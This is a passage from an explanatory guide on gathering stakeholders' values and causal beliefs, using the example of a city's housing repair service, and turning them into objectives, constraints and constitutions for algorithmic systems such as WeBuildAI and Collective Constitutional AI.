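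The city can use that idea as an informal test by working out whether people would still agree if they held each other's causal beliefs. The tenant and the neighbour both oppose rewarding fast repairs, with a score of −3 each. If the neighbour held the tenant's belief that speed harms health, her score would fall to −10 and she would still object. But if the tenant held the neighbour's belief that speed improves health, the tenant's score would rise to +4, in favour of the reward. Their shared opposition therefore depends on how long quick repairs last, which is an open question.

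Separate averages don't always change the result. For the manager, the tenant and the neighbour together, both methods give about −0.7, because all three value health equally and expect the same loss of choice. The methods differ only where people disagree about both the value of an outcome and the expected effect on it. Separate averages can also hide disagreement. The average value of 0 for benefit claims could describe two people who don't care about claims, but these two have directly opposed aims.

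People may also be unsure of their own beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study groups whose members each consider a range of probabilities plausible and so cannot always say which option they prefer. They examine a unanimity principle that also takes account of people who have not expressed an opinion, and show that in most cases it lets one person's tastes decide. They trace this result to spurious unanimity, which can arise here even if everyone considers the same range plausible. With a weaker condition, they derive rules that keep every combination of plausible beliefs instead of reducing them to one. For the city, this would mean keeping more than one map.

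### How well merged maps perform

Few studies have tested whether merging maps works better than building one together. Vo, Poole and Courtney (2005), in *An Empirical Comparison of Collective Causal Mapping Approaches*, summarise two that compared workshop maps with two other kinds of collective map, aggregate and congregate. Aggregate maps performed best at group level and congregate maps at organisation level, while workshops were best at getting people to share knowledge. Vo and colleagues suggest combining a workshop with one of the other methods. This fits the process described here, in which people draw maps alone before they meet, but the best method depends on the map's purpose.

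The most detailed evidence on accuracy comes from fishing. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020) reports a study, also published as a journal article, of how people in north-western Germany think pike populations work. In workshops, 218 anglers, angling club managers and fisheries managers each drew a fuzzy cognitive map. Seventeen fishery scientists also drew maps, which the researchers averaged into a reference map.

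The stakeholders' maps were merged in two steps. Each link's weight was averaged within each of the three groups, and the median of the three averages became its weight in the merged map. The comparison between a merged map and the scientists' map used only links with a weight of at least 0.33. The similarity score was the number of links the two maps shared divided by the number that appeared in either.

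| Map compared with the scientists' map | Strong links in common |
|---|---|
| All three groups, merged in two steps | About 70% |
| Each group on its own | 53% to 63% |
| Artificial maps with randomly drawn weights | About 30% |

In simulations of 10,000 random scenarios, the combined map also came closest to the scientists' map on average. This seems to be partly because the groups overlooked different things. Anglers emphasized fishing pressure, while both kinds of manager emphasized habitat quality.

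When the researchers averaged the maps of randomly sampled participants in a single step, larger samples produced maps further from the scientists' map. With the two-step method, the error kept falling as the sample grew. The researchers attribute the single-step result to anglers influencing one another, so that a larger sample adds more of the same bias. Their formula may also have contributed. It averages each link only over the people who drew it, so a new participant can easily add a link to the merged map but hardly ever removes one. The median in the two-step method drops any link that appears in only one of the three groups. The researchers did not test these two explanations separately.

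The figures measure agreement with 17 scientists, and the researchers accept that the scientists' map may not represent the best science. All participants worked from a standard set of concepts, though they could add their own, so the test largely skipped the problem of matching people's words. German anglers must also take a 30-hour course before they can get a licence, so they could be expected to share some of the scientists' knowledge and draw similar maps. The median worked best of the several methods the researchers compared for the second step, but they judged this with the same data and reference map, so its advantage might be smaller elsewhere.

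For the repair service, it isn't clear which reference map the city would use. Tenants may know something about painted-over mould that no surveyor does, and scoring against surveyors' maps would count that knowledge as an error. The two-step method is still worth borrowing, because it prevents a large group from outvoting a small one by sending more people. If tenants average −0.5 on the link from speed to quality, crews −0.2 and managers +0.5, the median of the three averages is −0.2 however many of each took part. But the median would still be −0.2 if managers averaged +1, so the city should publish all three averages.

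### Giving more weight to maps that differ

Averaging tends to hide minority views. If nine managers think that speed improves quality by 0.5 and one tenant thinks it lowers quality by 0.5, the average is +0.4. Adigun and colleagues instead propose giving more weight to maps whose predictions differ from those of the mixture, because an expert who agrees with the mixture changes its predictions little. They take the idea from the law of evidence, in which testimony is relevant only if it bears on the matter in dispute and tends to change how likely some fact is.

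The calculation has these steps:

1. The analyst averages the experts' maps, using starting weights that reflect his confidence in each of them.
2. He multiplies each expert's weighted matrix by the inverse of the averaged matrix, or by an approximation if it has no inverse. This imitates Bayes' rule, which divides one hypothesis's contribution by the total, and gives an adjusted map for each expert.
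3. He averages the adjusted maps with the starting weights. He then simulates this average and each adjusted map from the same starting levels, which represent the question he wants to answer.
4. He measures the distance εⱼ between the pattern that expert j's adjusted map settles into and the pattern of the average.
5. He gives expert j the new weight rⱼ = εⱼ / Σₖ εₖ and averages the original maps again.

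An expert can have a large weight on one question and a small weight on another. Adigun and colleagues tried this on the seven artificial experts they had made by altering a map of stroke risk. In one run, the first expert started with a weight of 50% and ended with 8% to 13%, depending on the question. Another started with 5% and ended with 16% to 18%. On the question of what happens as a person ages, the ordinary mixture predicted no risk of stroke, while the reweighted mixture predicted a cycle in which the risk kept returning.

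The second answer sounds more sensible, but this is weak evidence for the scheme. Adigun and colleagues don't report which mixture was closer to the original stroke map. Their experts differed only because of random changes to that map, so an expert who stood out had probably just received more damaging changes. Among real people, someone may differ from the rest because she knows something they don't or because she is mistaken, and the city can't tell which from the distance between predictions. The scheme includes a separate credibility weight to deal with this, but Adigun and colleagues set it to 1 for everyone in their test. Participants who knew the rule could also gain influence by exaggerating. The city could use the distances more modestly, to identify the people who differ most and interview them again.

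### Ranking values by wisdom

All these methods deal with causal beliefs, and values need different treatment. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue against averaging values at all. People's values depend on their circumstances, and an average doesn't show which value suits which situation. People also learn, so an average or a median would reflect "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

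Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, was an early attempt to collect values for language models in this way. A chatbot interviews each participant about how a model should answer a particular question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what the participant pays attention to when making such choices, and keeps only what matters to them beyond the practicalities. If someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, the chatbot would keep whether the place allows an intimate conversation, but not whether it is open. The result is a card that describes one value in a few lines. One participant's value was to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and another's was to help her find people with more life experience.

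Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Klingefjord and colleagues use a fairly narrow definition, in which value A is wiser than value B for someone if they no longer need B in that situation once they have learned to choose by A. This might be because A captures what was important about B or balances B with something else. The judgements form a graph whose arrows run from less wise to wiser values, each arrow labelled with the situation it applies to.

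A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the method on three deliberately divisive questions. 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people as experts.

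These results are encouraging for such a divisive subject, but they mostly measure participants' satisfaction. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work, so the trial could not show whether people would like how the model behaved. A chatbot also ran the interviews and wrote the cards, and chatbot interviewers can add claims that people never made. A judgement about which value is wiser may also contain a causal belief. Someone might prefer the advice of older people because she expects it to lead to fewer regrets, and evidence about regret could then change her ranking. The city would need to ask people why one value seems wiser and put any causal beliefs in their answers into a causal map.

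The method's attention to circumstances would suit the repair service, because the tenant wants to be at home when a crew comes but gives this up once the wait passes about ten days. An average weight for "choice of appointment" would not capture that change. But Klingefjord and colleagues say their approach is not the best for situations that are basically about winning and losing. If two families need the last crew on a Friday afternoon, neither has to be less wise than the other, and the city needs a rule about who goes first.

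### When to keep several maps

The city can safely merge maps that differ only in how strong they make the same links, or that cover different parts of the service without contradicting each other. If some people left out a link, the city should ask them about it before merging it. It should keep separate maps if people put opposite signs on a link that affects what the city would choose, or if the merged map predicts something that none of its contributors expect.

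Before doing so, the facilitator should check whether both sides could be right about different cases. The tenant may live in an old block where walls take weeks to dry, while most of the manager's experience may come from newer buildings where a quick repair stops the damage. An average would then be wrong for both kinds of building. Both people might accept a more accurate map in which the effect of repair speed depends on the type of building.

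If stakeholders still disagree, the city should keep one map for each distinct position rather than one for each person. Two or three maps are usually few enough to simulate and explain to a committee. The analyst can group people by the sign they give to the disputed links and average the weights within each group. These groups may not match job titles, since a crew leader may well side with the tenants.

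The city can then check each design against every map instead of choosing one map in advance. Rewarding speed improves health in the manager's map but harms it in the tenant's. Making repairs last longer improves health in the tenant's map and has no effect in the manager's, so it seems the safer choice for health while the dispute is unresolved, though neither map includes its cost. The manager should first confirm that he does expect no effect. Meanwhile, the city can collect data on how often damp returns after quick and slow jobs, and drop whichever map turns out to be wrong.

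## Turning maps and values into an objective

The city now has causal maps that differ on speed, a list of things people want for their own sake, and a few limits they refused to trade away. Software can't optimize for any of these as they stand. An objective combines wishes and causal beliefs in one formula, so the data team has to track which parts come from wishes and which from beliefs.

### From a causal map to a value tree

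A value tree is a hierarchy that breaks broad values down into narrower ones. Tosunlu, Guillaume and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *Conflict Transformation and management. From Cognitive Maps to Value Trees*, give a procedure for deriving one from a causal map:

1. Restate each concept as a value by putting "valuing" in front of it, and drop concepts that can't be restated this way. One concept, the fundamental value, must have arrows coming in but none going out.
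2. Start at the fundamental value and turn each arrow round, so that it runs from an end to a means. If x raises y, x is a means to y. If x lowers y, the opposite of x is a means to y. Drop anything that does not lead to the fundamental value.
3. Break any cycle by deleting the last arrow of the longest path. If several paths are equally long, the stakeholder chooses.
4. Give each means a single end. If it serves two, keep the arrow on the shorter route to the fundamental value.
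5. If the routes are equally long, ask whether the person's preferences about the means for one end depend on their preferences about it for the other. If they don't, split the means in two. If they do, merge the ends.

Their example of splitting is someone who prefers junk food for pleasure and organic food for health. Their example of merging is a dinner where the choice between fish and meat depends on the wine, so food and drink become one value.

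In the tenant's map, both health and trust have arrows coming in and none going out, so the facilitator has to add a fundamental value above them, such as "a decent home". The procedure then gives this tree, assuming she wants lasting repairs for two independent reasons:

- A decent home
  - Health
    - Lasting repairs, so that the flat stays dry
      - Less speed
  - Trust
    - Lasting repairs, so that the city keeps its word
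      - Less speed
    - Speed

Her tree includes both speed and its opposite, because she thinks a quick repair builds trust but doesn't last. The manager's tree has speed under both health and trust. It leaves out lasting repairs because they lead to nothing in his map.

The manager and the tenant both want healthy tenants who trust the department, but someone who saw only their trees might think their values differ. This is because the lower branches are beliefs about what leads to the goals at the top, written as if they were values. The city should therefore take its goals from the top of the tree and treat everything below as a claim that might be wrong.

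The procedure can also delete important beliefs. A tree can't contain a loop, such as the one between hurried work and the repair queue, so one of the loop's arrows must be deleted. The rule about shorter routes is also risky, because a route's length depends on how finely someone divides a chain of causes. If the tenant had put "dry walls" between lasting repairs and health, the route through trust would have been shorter, and the procedure would have cut the connection between lasting repairs and her son's breathing. The data team should keep the causal map next to the tree and check every deleted arrow with the person who drew it.

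Tosunlu and colleagues tried the procedure on the Kurdish-Turkish conflict, with one academic representing the Kurdish side and one opposition politician representing the Turkish side. They saw no common ground in the two maps, but in the trees they saw a possible match between ending repressive policies on one side and improving democratic institutions on the other. The researchers found this match themselves, and they describe the exercise as a test of the method rather than a peace proposal.

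### Groundwater planning in Tunisia

A larger trial took place in Limaoua, a farming area in southern Tunisia. Users take about 47 million cubic metres of water a year from the local aquifer, which regains only 36 million. The regional agricultural authority wanted farmers to manage shared wells through a collective group, an idea that had failed there in the 2000s. Tosunlu, Guillaume and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating problem structuring methods with formal design theory*, describe how they helped plan the new attempt.

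The team interviewed stakeholders, drew a map for each kind of stakeholder, and merged the maps into one. They could do this because every map led to an aim connected with agriculture. Since there was no open conflict, the team deliberately focused on what the maps had in common, and three workshops followed.

| Workshop | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small and large farmers, in separate groups | An exchange of concerns, and lessons from another area with a collective group |
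| 2 | 18 farmers, officials and other stakeholders | A shared aim: organise farmers under an authority that guarantees sustainable farming, better incomes, water control and access to subsidies |
| 3 | 33 people, including 18 farmers, two facilitators and three of the researchers | Seven actions |

Five of the actions drew on existing water plans: fighting corruption in the administration, regulating illegal drilling, renegotiating farmers' debts, training farmers to grow new crops, and making the collective group financially viable. The other two were new actions that participants wanted, a collective permit scheme for small farmers and changes to the law on such groups.

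The researchers derived a value tree from the merged map but did not explicitly present it to the stakeholders. They used it to check that the seven actions fitted the group's values, and found a place for each one. The matching was loose. For example, they placed debt relief under "valuing efficiency over bureaucracy" and collective permits under "valuing alternatives for water resources". Almost any sensible action would probably have passed this check, and the farmers might have matched the actions differently.

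Because the merged map kept only the ideas people had in common, the researchers later added others from individual interviews and the last workshop. These included a disagreement between small and large farmers about permits for new wells, and the idea that cheap electricity from solar panels encourages farmers to pump more water. A team setting an objective needs to know about both, since the permits involve a real conflict of interests and the solar panels could undo a policy meant to save water.

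The researchers report that the participants found the proposals convincing and that the authority could act on them. Political instability then kept the researchers from learning whether the group was ever formed. They also found the third workshop less inventive than they had hoped, partly because many participants were already committed to the group. The Arabic-speaking facilitators did not know the design theory, and the researchers, who knew it, did not speak Arabic. The case shows that a team can take people from interviews to an agreed plan this way, but not that the value tree improved the plan. The project did not involve an AI system.

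### From values to norms to requirements

A value tree shows what people want but not what a builder must do for them. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel addresses this with a value hierarchy. As Delft Design for Values (2018) explains, it translates values into norms, which state what someone ought to do or avoid, and then translates norms into design requirements. In one of his examples, chicken housing, the value of animal welfare leads to the norm that hens should have enough living space, which leads to the requirement of a minimum floor area for each hen.

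In slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel distinguishes specifying a value from conceptualising it, which is clarifying what the value means in general. A doctor could help the repair service conceptualise health, but specifying it for that service requires someone who knows what happens to a bathroom wall after a crew leaves.

| Value | Norm | Requirement |
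|---|---|---|
| Health | The city should not leave a home damp | The scheduler books a moisture reading six weeks after every damp repair |
| Health | No child should spend a night without heating | A heating fault in a home with children goes ahead of every other job that day |
| Knowing who comes in | Nobody should enter without the tenant's agreement | The tenant picks the appointment, or agrees in advance to a visit with the city's key |

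No step down the hierarchy follows by logic alone. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a digital farming project, illustrates this with autonomy. One norm is not to manipulate users' decisions, and a matching requirement is to show users all their options with the pros and cons. Another team could start from the same value and require fewer options because long lists might confuse people. Each step therefore needs a written reason that participants can dispute. Many of these reasons will be causal beliefs, such as the belief that a moisture reading will prompt someone to act.

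The reasons are also useful when a requirement proves impractical, because the builder can look for another way to satisfy the norm. Sometimes a new design removes a conflict between values. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts van de Poel's example of the Oosterschelde in the Netherlands. The original plan was to close it off with a dam to protect the land from flooding. Fishermen, water sports enthusiasts and environmental organisations objected that this would destroy the saltwater ecosystem. Engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather.

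The city could try something similar by splitting a repair into two visits. One crew would stop the leak within a day, and another would finish the wall once it had dried. This could build trust without hurried plastering. But the tenant loses pay for each day she stays at home, so the second visit would have to be in the evening or at a weekend.

### Five places where a result can go

What people said about a value largely determines where it belongs in the system.

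| What participants said | Where it goes | In the repair service |
|---|---|---|
| They want more of something and would trade some of it for something else | Target | Faults that stay fixed |
| They refuse to trade it, even when pressed | Constraint | No child spends a night without heating |
| They can compare the harm of two kinds of mistake | Threshold | When to send a crew the same day |
| It calls for judgement about each case | Written principle | How a chatbot answers a worried tenant |
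| They reject the system, or nobody can measure what matters | Reason not to build | The city keeps its human schedulers |

A threshold can be calculated from participants' judgments of how bad one mistake is compared with another. Suppose they say that missing one urgent fault is as bad as making four unnecessary same-day visits. If p is the probability that a fault is urgent, a same-day visit is worthwhile when 4p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 20%. Applying this rule requires an actual probability, so the city would first have to check what share of faults with a score of 80 turned out to be urgent. Participants can also set a threshold directly, by marking the point on a scale where the system's response should change.

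Written principles suit language models, which can act on a sentence such as "Do not promise a date that no crew has confirmed". But they are a poor substitute for a constraint, because a model trained on a principle may follow it only most of the time, while a scheduler with a constraint can reject every plan that leaves a child without heating.

Reasons not to build are easiest to act on before the city signs a contract. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) mentions software designed to set school start times in Boston. Its developers tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other values and constraints that mattered to the people affected. After those people objected, Boston did not adopt it. For the repair service, a missing record could be reason enough not to build the scheduler, because it can't learn which repairs last if nobody notes whether a fault came back.

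### Whether to reward fast repairs

Suppose the participants agree that health should count for 0.7 of the target and trust for 0.3. The data team multiplies these weights by the effects of speed in each map:

score = 0.7 × effect on health + 0.3 × effect on trust

| | Effect of speed on health | Effect of speed on trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's map | −0.4 | +0.25 | −0.205 |
| Manager's map | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.57 |
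| Averaged map | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.36 |

A team that had only the averaged map would reward speed. But the average favours speed so clearly partly because the tenant and the manager hold opposite beliefs about lasting quality, which cancel out. The weights are the same in every row, so the dispute is about facts, and discussing values further won't settle it.

The weights look more exact than they are. Nobody can tell a concern for health of 0.7 from one of 0.65, and the third decimal place in −0.205 is meaningless. It is more useful to check how far the weights can move before the decision changes. Speed scores above zero in the manager's map whatever the weights are, but below zero in the tenant's map if the weight on health is more than about 0.38. The participants therefore don't need to settle the exact weight if they agree that health matters at least as much as trust.

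Before it sets the reward, the city should check its records to see whether fast repairs last. For each job, it can look up how soon the crew finished and whether the tenant reported the same fault within six months. A simple comparison could mislead, because crews may finish easy jobs sooner and easy jobs may rarely fail. The analyst should compare similar faults in similar buildings and ask the schedulers how they choose which job comes first. The analyst should also separate the days before a crew arrives from the hours it spends on site, since the tenant objects to hurried work and the manager to long waits. If 10% of slow repairs fail and 15% of fast ones do, the city needs about 680 jobs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The records also leave out tenants who have stopped reporting faults, so somebody should inspect a random sample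 of flats.

The facilitator should ask both people beforehand what each result would change. If fast repairs last as long as slow ones, the tenant's link from speed to quality becomes zero and her score rises to +0.15, which would give her reason to accept the reward. If fast repairs fail more often, the manager's score stays at +0.57, because nothing in his map depends on how long repairs last. His score would fall only if he also accepted that returning damp harms health and trust. Adding all the tenant's links through quality to his map would lower his score to about +0.2, which still favours speed because he expects families to benefit from shorter waits. The city should start with the records on returning faults, but it will also need evidence on how much a shorter wait improves health.

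Until the city has that evidence, it could reward repairs that last, which score +0.71 in the tenant's map and 0 in the manager's. On the averaged map, lasting repairs and speed score almost the same, at 0.355 and 0.36. Anyone who looked only at the average would think the choice between them hardly mattered.

### Systems built from participants' answers

A few projects have turned participants' answers into a working system. In WeBuildAI, Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose recipients by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of recipients got 70% of the donations. Giving more to those in greater need could mean longer drives for volunteers.

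The study began with 23 participants, including donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and the non-profit's staff, and 15 of them completed every individual session. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, poverty and the date of their last donation. The researchers used these choices to train a model of each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then look at decisions made by both models and pick the one that represented them better. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second one and third none, and the recipient with the most points ranks first overall.

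When tested on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants also trusted it and considered it fair. These results come from historical data and interviews, so they don't show what happened to food deliveries afterwards. The people who eat the food took no part, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The researchers explain that these people rarely know where the food comes from and that the non-profit had no contact details for them.

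*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used written principles instead of individual models. It built on Constitutional AI, which trains a language model to follow a list of principles called a constitution. A sample of 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The study excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI.

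The researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, while one with 100% and 50% scores 0.5. The cut-off was 0.723, so neither would have been included. This cut-off has no democratic meaning, because it came from matching the length of the constitution that Anthropic already used, which contained 95 separate ideas. The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, because this made the training more likely to work.

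The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model with the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively rather than refuse to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. The benchmarks therefore show that the public constitution did no damage and may have helped, but they don't show that the participants got the behaviour they voted for.

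*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is partly unfair, because multiplying the groups' support prevents the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one. But this protects only people who vote alike in large enough numbers to form a group. With two groups, a small minority spread across both would have had no such protection.

Votes also don't show people's reasons, which Grounded Constitutional AI starts from. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes to a chatbot in nonsense words. Someone preferred the longer of two polite replies and explained in writing that the shorter one sounded dismissive. From the vote alone, one might guess that they liked the detail.

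A language model turns such explanations into general principles. It does the same with statements from a survey on how AI should behave, because people choosing between ordinary replies seldom mention rare but serious dangers. Software then groups similar principles, and a language model summarises each group. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring principles from each source. For comparison, they made another constitution from people's choices alone.

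Of 51 people who compared the two constitutions, 41 preferred the grounded one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. The researchers also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution and gave both versions 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They coded the answers themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of those from the grounded version, compared with 37% from the other. The two versions scored nearly the same on general knowledge and social bias. The grounded constitution drew on both reasons and survey statements, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the differences.

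Bell and colleagues warn that their method produces only candidate principles, and they advise developers to check these with stakeholders before training a model on them. The method's scores don't count as stakeholder support, because the people whose words went into the principles never saw the result.

### Taking the draft back to participants

The city needs the same check, because turning interviews into a formula can lose much of what people said. Proxies are a common cause. WeBuildAI kept the factors that participants mentioned most often and that had reliable data, and used poverty rates as one sign of need. One food pantry in the study served 500 people a month, and the poverty rate in its clients' neighbourhood was 5%. People who go to a food pantry are probably poorer than their neighbours, so the rate could understate the pantry's need.

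For each proxy, the facilitator can ask participants how the number could improve while what they care about gets worse. If the city rewards repairs with no repeat report within six months, the tenant might answer that people will give up reporting, and a crew leader might say that his office could log a returning leak as a new one. The city can partly address both problems by inspecting some finished jobs at random and counting what the inspectors find.

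Most tenants can judge the order of repairs a formula produces, even if they can't judge the formula itself. The data team could run the draft objective on last winter's faults, show participants pairs of homes in the order crews would have visited them, and ask, "This family waits two days and that one waits nine. Is that right?" When someone says no, the facilitator asks why, since the cause could be a wrong weight, a missing constraint or a fact the city never recorded. If the team changes the objective, it should test the new version on different pairs, because otherwise it could adjust the weights until the old examples looked right.

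Participants should also see the whole draft. When Bell and colleagues asked another 50 people to rate principles one at a time, the ratings hardly differed between the two constitutions, even though people who saw the constitutions whole strongly preferred one. A tenant might likewise approve of every line in the city's draft but notice, after reading it all, that it never mentions the owner of the flat below the leak.

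This second round should include some people who were not in the first, because those who helped write the draft may read their own intentions into it. Participants also need to be able to reject the draft. If they object to the order in a large share of the pairs, for reasons that have little to do with the weights, the team has probably chosen the wrong target and should go back to the value tree.

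## When the results can legitimately guide the objective

Suppose the forty tenants who took part approve the draft objective, and the housing department announces that "tenants have chosen" to reward lasting repairs. Their interviews are evidence of what they value, and their causal maps are evidence of how repairs work, but neither gives them the right to decide for the city's other tenants.

### Three uses of the same results

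The city can use the results in three ways, each with its own standard. The answers are evidence of what people value only if they are the participants' own and stay the same when the facilitator changes the wording. To claim that most tenants hold a value, the city also needs a sample that resembles tenants in general. A belief is evidence of how the world works only if it is true, and it helps if the person who holds it has seen what they describe. The city can treat the results as a decision, however accurate they are, only if someone entitled to make that decision has handed it to the participants, under rules that other affected people could know and challenge.

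A mistake in the process can ruin one of these uses and hardly touch the others.

| What went wrong | Evidence of values | Evidence of causes | Authority to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 12 tenants took part | Shows that someone holds a value, not how many do | Little harm, because one witness can report painted-over mould | None, unless the council gave the 12 this task |
| No subtenants took part | Their values are missing | Anything only they have seen is missing | Weak wherever the decision affects them |
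| The facilitator suggested answers | Unreliable | Unreliable until someone checks the claims | Weakened |
| Tenants misjudged how long walls take to dry | Their ends survive, but their wishes about means may not | Wrong | Intact, if they had the right to decide and fair access to the facts |
| The city had already signed the contract | Little harm | Little harm | None over anything the contract fixes |

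An elected council doesn't lose its authority each time it gets a fact wrong, so the fourth row is less odd than it may look. Being correct about drying times also doesn't give a surveyor any special right to decide how long families should wait.

### The case for giving people a say

People have a claim to a say in rules they live under and cannot easily escape. A tenant can't take her repairs to another landlord without moving house. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, extend this argument to AI in general. They argue that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on AI so heavily that people in digital societies can no longer opt out of it. This is an argument about authority, so it would hold even if involving the tenants did nothing to improve the scheduler.

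Affected people also know things that designers don't. The tenant knew that crews painted over mould, and the crew leader knew why. Jauhar and colleagues count such information as the practical benefit of participation, in addition to the benefit of a fairer process. But the value of this information is only a reason to listen to tenants, because a city could take their evidence as seriously as a surveyor's and still decide without giving them a vote.

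Finally, a fair procedure can make a contested choice acceptable to those who lose. When two families need the last crew on a Friday afternoon, no rule will please both. The family that waits has more reason to accept the result if it had a real chance to influence the rule and if the same rule could favour it next time.

Acceptance alone proves little, however. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) report in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that international development agencies have used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Tenants might likewise stop objecting to the scheduler after a pleasant town hall meeting, even though nobody has answered their objections.

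### What people want and what is right

Suppose all forty participants agree that tenants who are behind on rent should wait longest for repairs. The city has learned something about its tenants, but the agreement doesn't make the rule fair.

In *How to build a campfire?*, van Uffelen, ten Caat and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to participatory modelling, in which stakeholders help to build a computer model. They argue that including stakeholders is not enough to make a decision just or legitimate, because people's preferences may rest on false information or self-interest, and some of those affected, such as future generations, never take part. They suggest using the model to explore what justice requires in a particular case, without expecting it to give the answer.

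The researchers tried this in Noordoost, a fairly privileged neighbourhood of Utrecht in the Netherlands, where buildings have to stop using natural gas for heating by 2050. The city had to decide whether to let households choose their own replacement or steer them towards a quick change. Stakeholders from the city government, a neighbourhood cooperative and the grid operator set the scope in a workshop. Then 635 residents completed an online survey, and the researchers modelled the cost of three scenarios and the public space each would take up. At a final workshop, seven stakeholders discussed the results and moved an arrow on the wall between "individual freedom" and "steering". It started at 6.4 out of 10, slightly towards steering, and ended much further in that direction.

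The participants' reasons are more useful than the position of the arrow. Some argued that steering would give the poorest residents more freedom, because shared heating would become too expensive for them if many of their neighbours bought heat pumps. Other people can check that argument and reply to it.

The researchers had also added two statements on behalf of people outside the neighbourhood. One was that climate change mostly harms people and nature elsewhere, and the other was that heat pumps require more materials from harmful mining than shared heating does. Both became further reasons for steering. Somebody has to speak for absent people, but whoever does so also chooses what to say for them. A more balanced exercise might have added a statement for a future household stuck with a heating network it can't leave.

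The repair service has the same problem on a smaller scale. The city should check the participants' wishes against standards they did not set, such as the law on equal treatment, and tell them which wishes it won't follow and why. This check would rule out leaving people without heat as punishment for rent arrears, however many tenants favoured it.

### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

People who have gone without something for years may stop wanting it. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. A tenant who has heated only one room for ten winters may tell the facilitator that one warm room is enough. If the city sets its targets by what people ask for, those who have had the worst service may get the least.

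*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) describes a related problem in San Francisco's schools. In 2011 the school district began to assign pupils with an algorithm that used each family's ranked list of schools. Parents could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked, and the algorithm satisfied families' preferences as efficiently as the number of places allowed. The district hoped for diverse classrooms and equal access, but the system made segregation worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign it.

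Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and found that the rankings reflected much more than what people wanted for their children. Researching schools took a lot of time. White, well-off parents said their peers strongly preferred a few schools thought to be the best. Parents without a car could not use schools that had no suitable bus route. The district gave priority to children from the neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most of these children got their first choice, but many still went to schools that served their pupils poorly. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

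A mother who ranks a good school low because no bus goes there may still want it as much as ever, and might choose it if the district added a bus. The formula for support, which multiplies a value by an expected effect, helps to separate her situation from adaptation, in which people learn to want less. Suppose one tenant values a warm bedroom at 10 but expects that reporting a broken radiator would raise her chance of a warm bedroom by only 0.1, because nobody came last time. Her neighbour values it at 2 and expects an effect of 0.5. Both score 1, and neither reports the fault. A record of repair crews turning up might persuade the first tenant to report it, but it would do less for the neighbour, who may have adapted to the cold.

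The facilitator can look for adaptation by asking the neighbour what she would want for a friend who moved into the same flat. He can also tell her what tenants in newer buildings get, then ask about the bedroom again. Neither question is conclusive, because she may simply like a cold bedroom.

Looking too hard for adaptation is also dangerous, because if the city can dismiss a poor tenant's answer as adapted, it can dismiss almost anything she says. A sensible safeguard is to let the city use suspected adaptation only as a reason to give her more than she asks for, such as the legal minimum temperature, and not as a reason to take away something she says she wants.

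Robertson and Salehi still consider preferences a useful signal. They suggest letting families weight factors such as distance and language programmes, comment on the system's rules, and discuss with each other what the schools should achieve. Weights wouldn't correct for adaptation, since people can give a low weight to something they have stopped hoping for. But the district could learn from them that distance had ruled out a school the family otherwise liked.

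### Beliefs that may be false

At the final Utrecht workshop, seven of the 12 people who answered a poll thought that heat pumps would be the cheapest solution for the neighbourhood, and two chose shared heating. In the researchers' model, steering people towards shared heating required the least total investment. (Only seven stakeholders attended, so at least five of the poll's answers must have come from researchers or their professional partners.)

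The majority could still have been right, because the model left out end-user costs, which some of them may have had in mind, and participants questioned its accuracy. Participants removed the cost estimate from the discussion because they considered it too weak to support a conclusion, although almost all of them said afterwards that such estimates were highly relevant. It would have been better to keep the estimate as a range and ask whether any figure within it would change the decision.

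Stakeholders' beliefs may be false and need to be checked, as do the designers' own. The people who built the health-care algorithm discussed at the start were wrong about what past spending showed. False beliefs make the results less reliable as evidence of causes, but they don't change what people ultimately want. The tenant will still want her son to breathe easily, whatever the records show about quick repairs.

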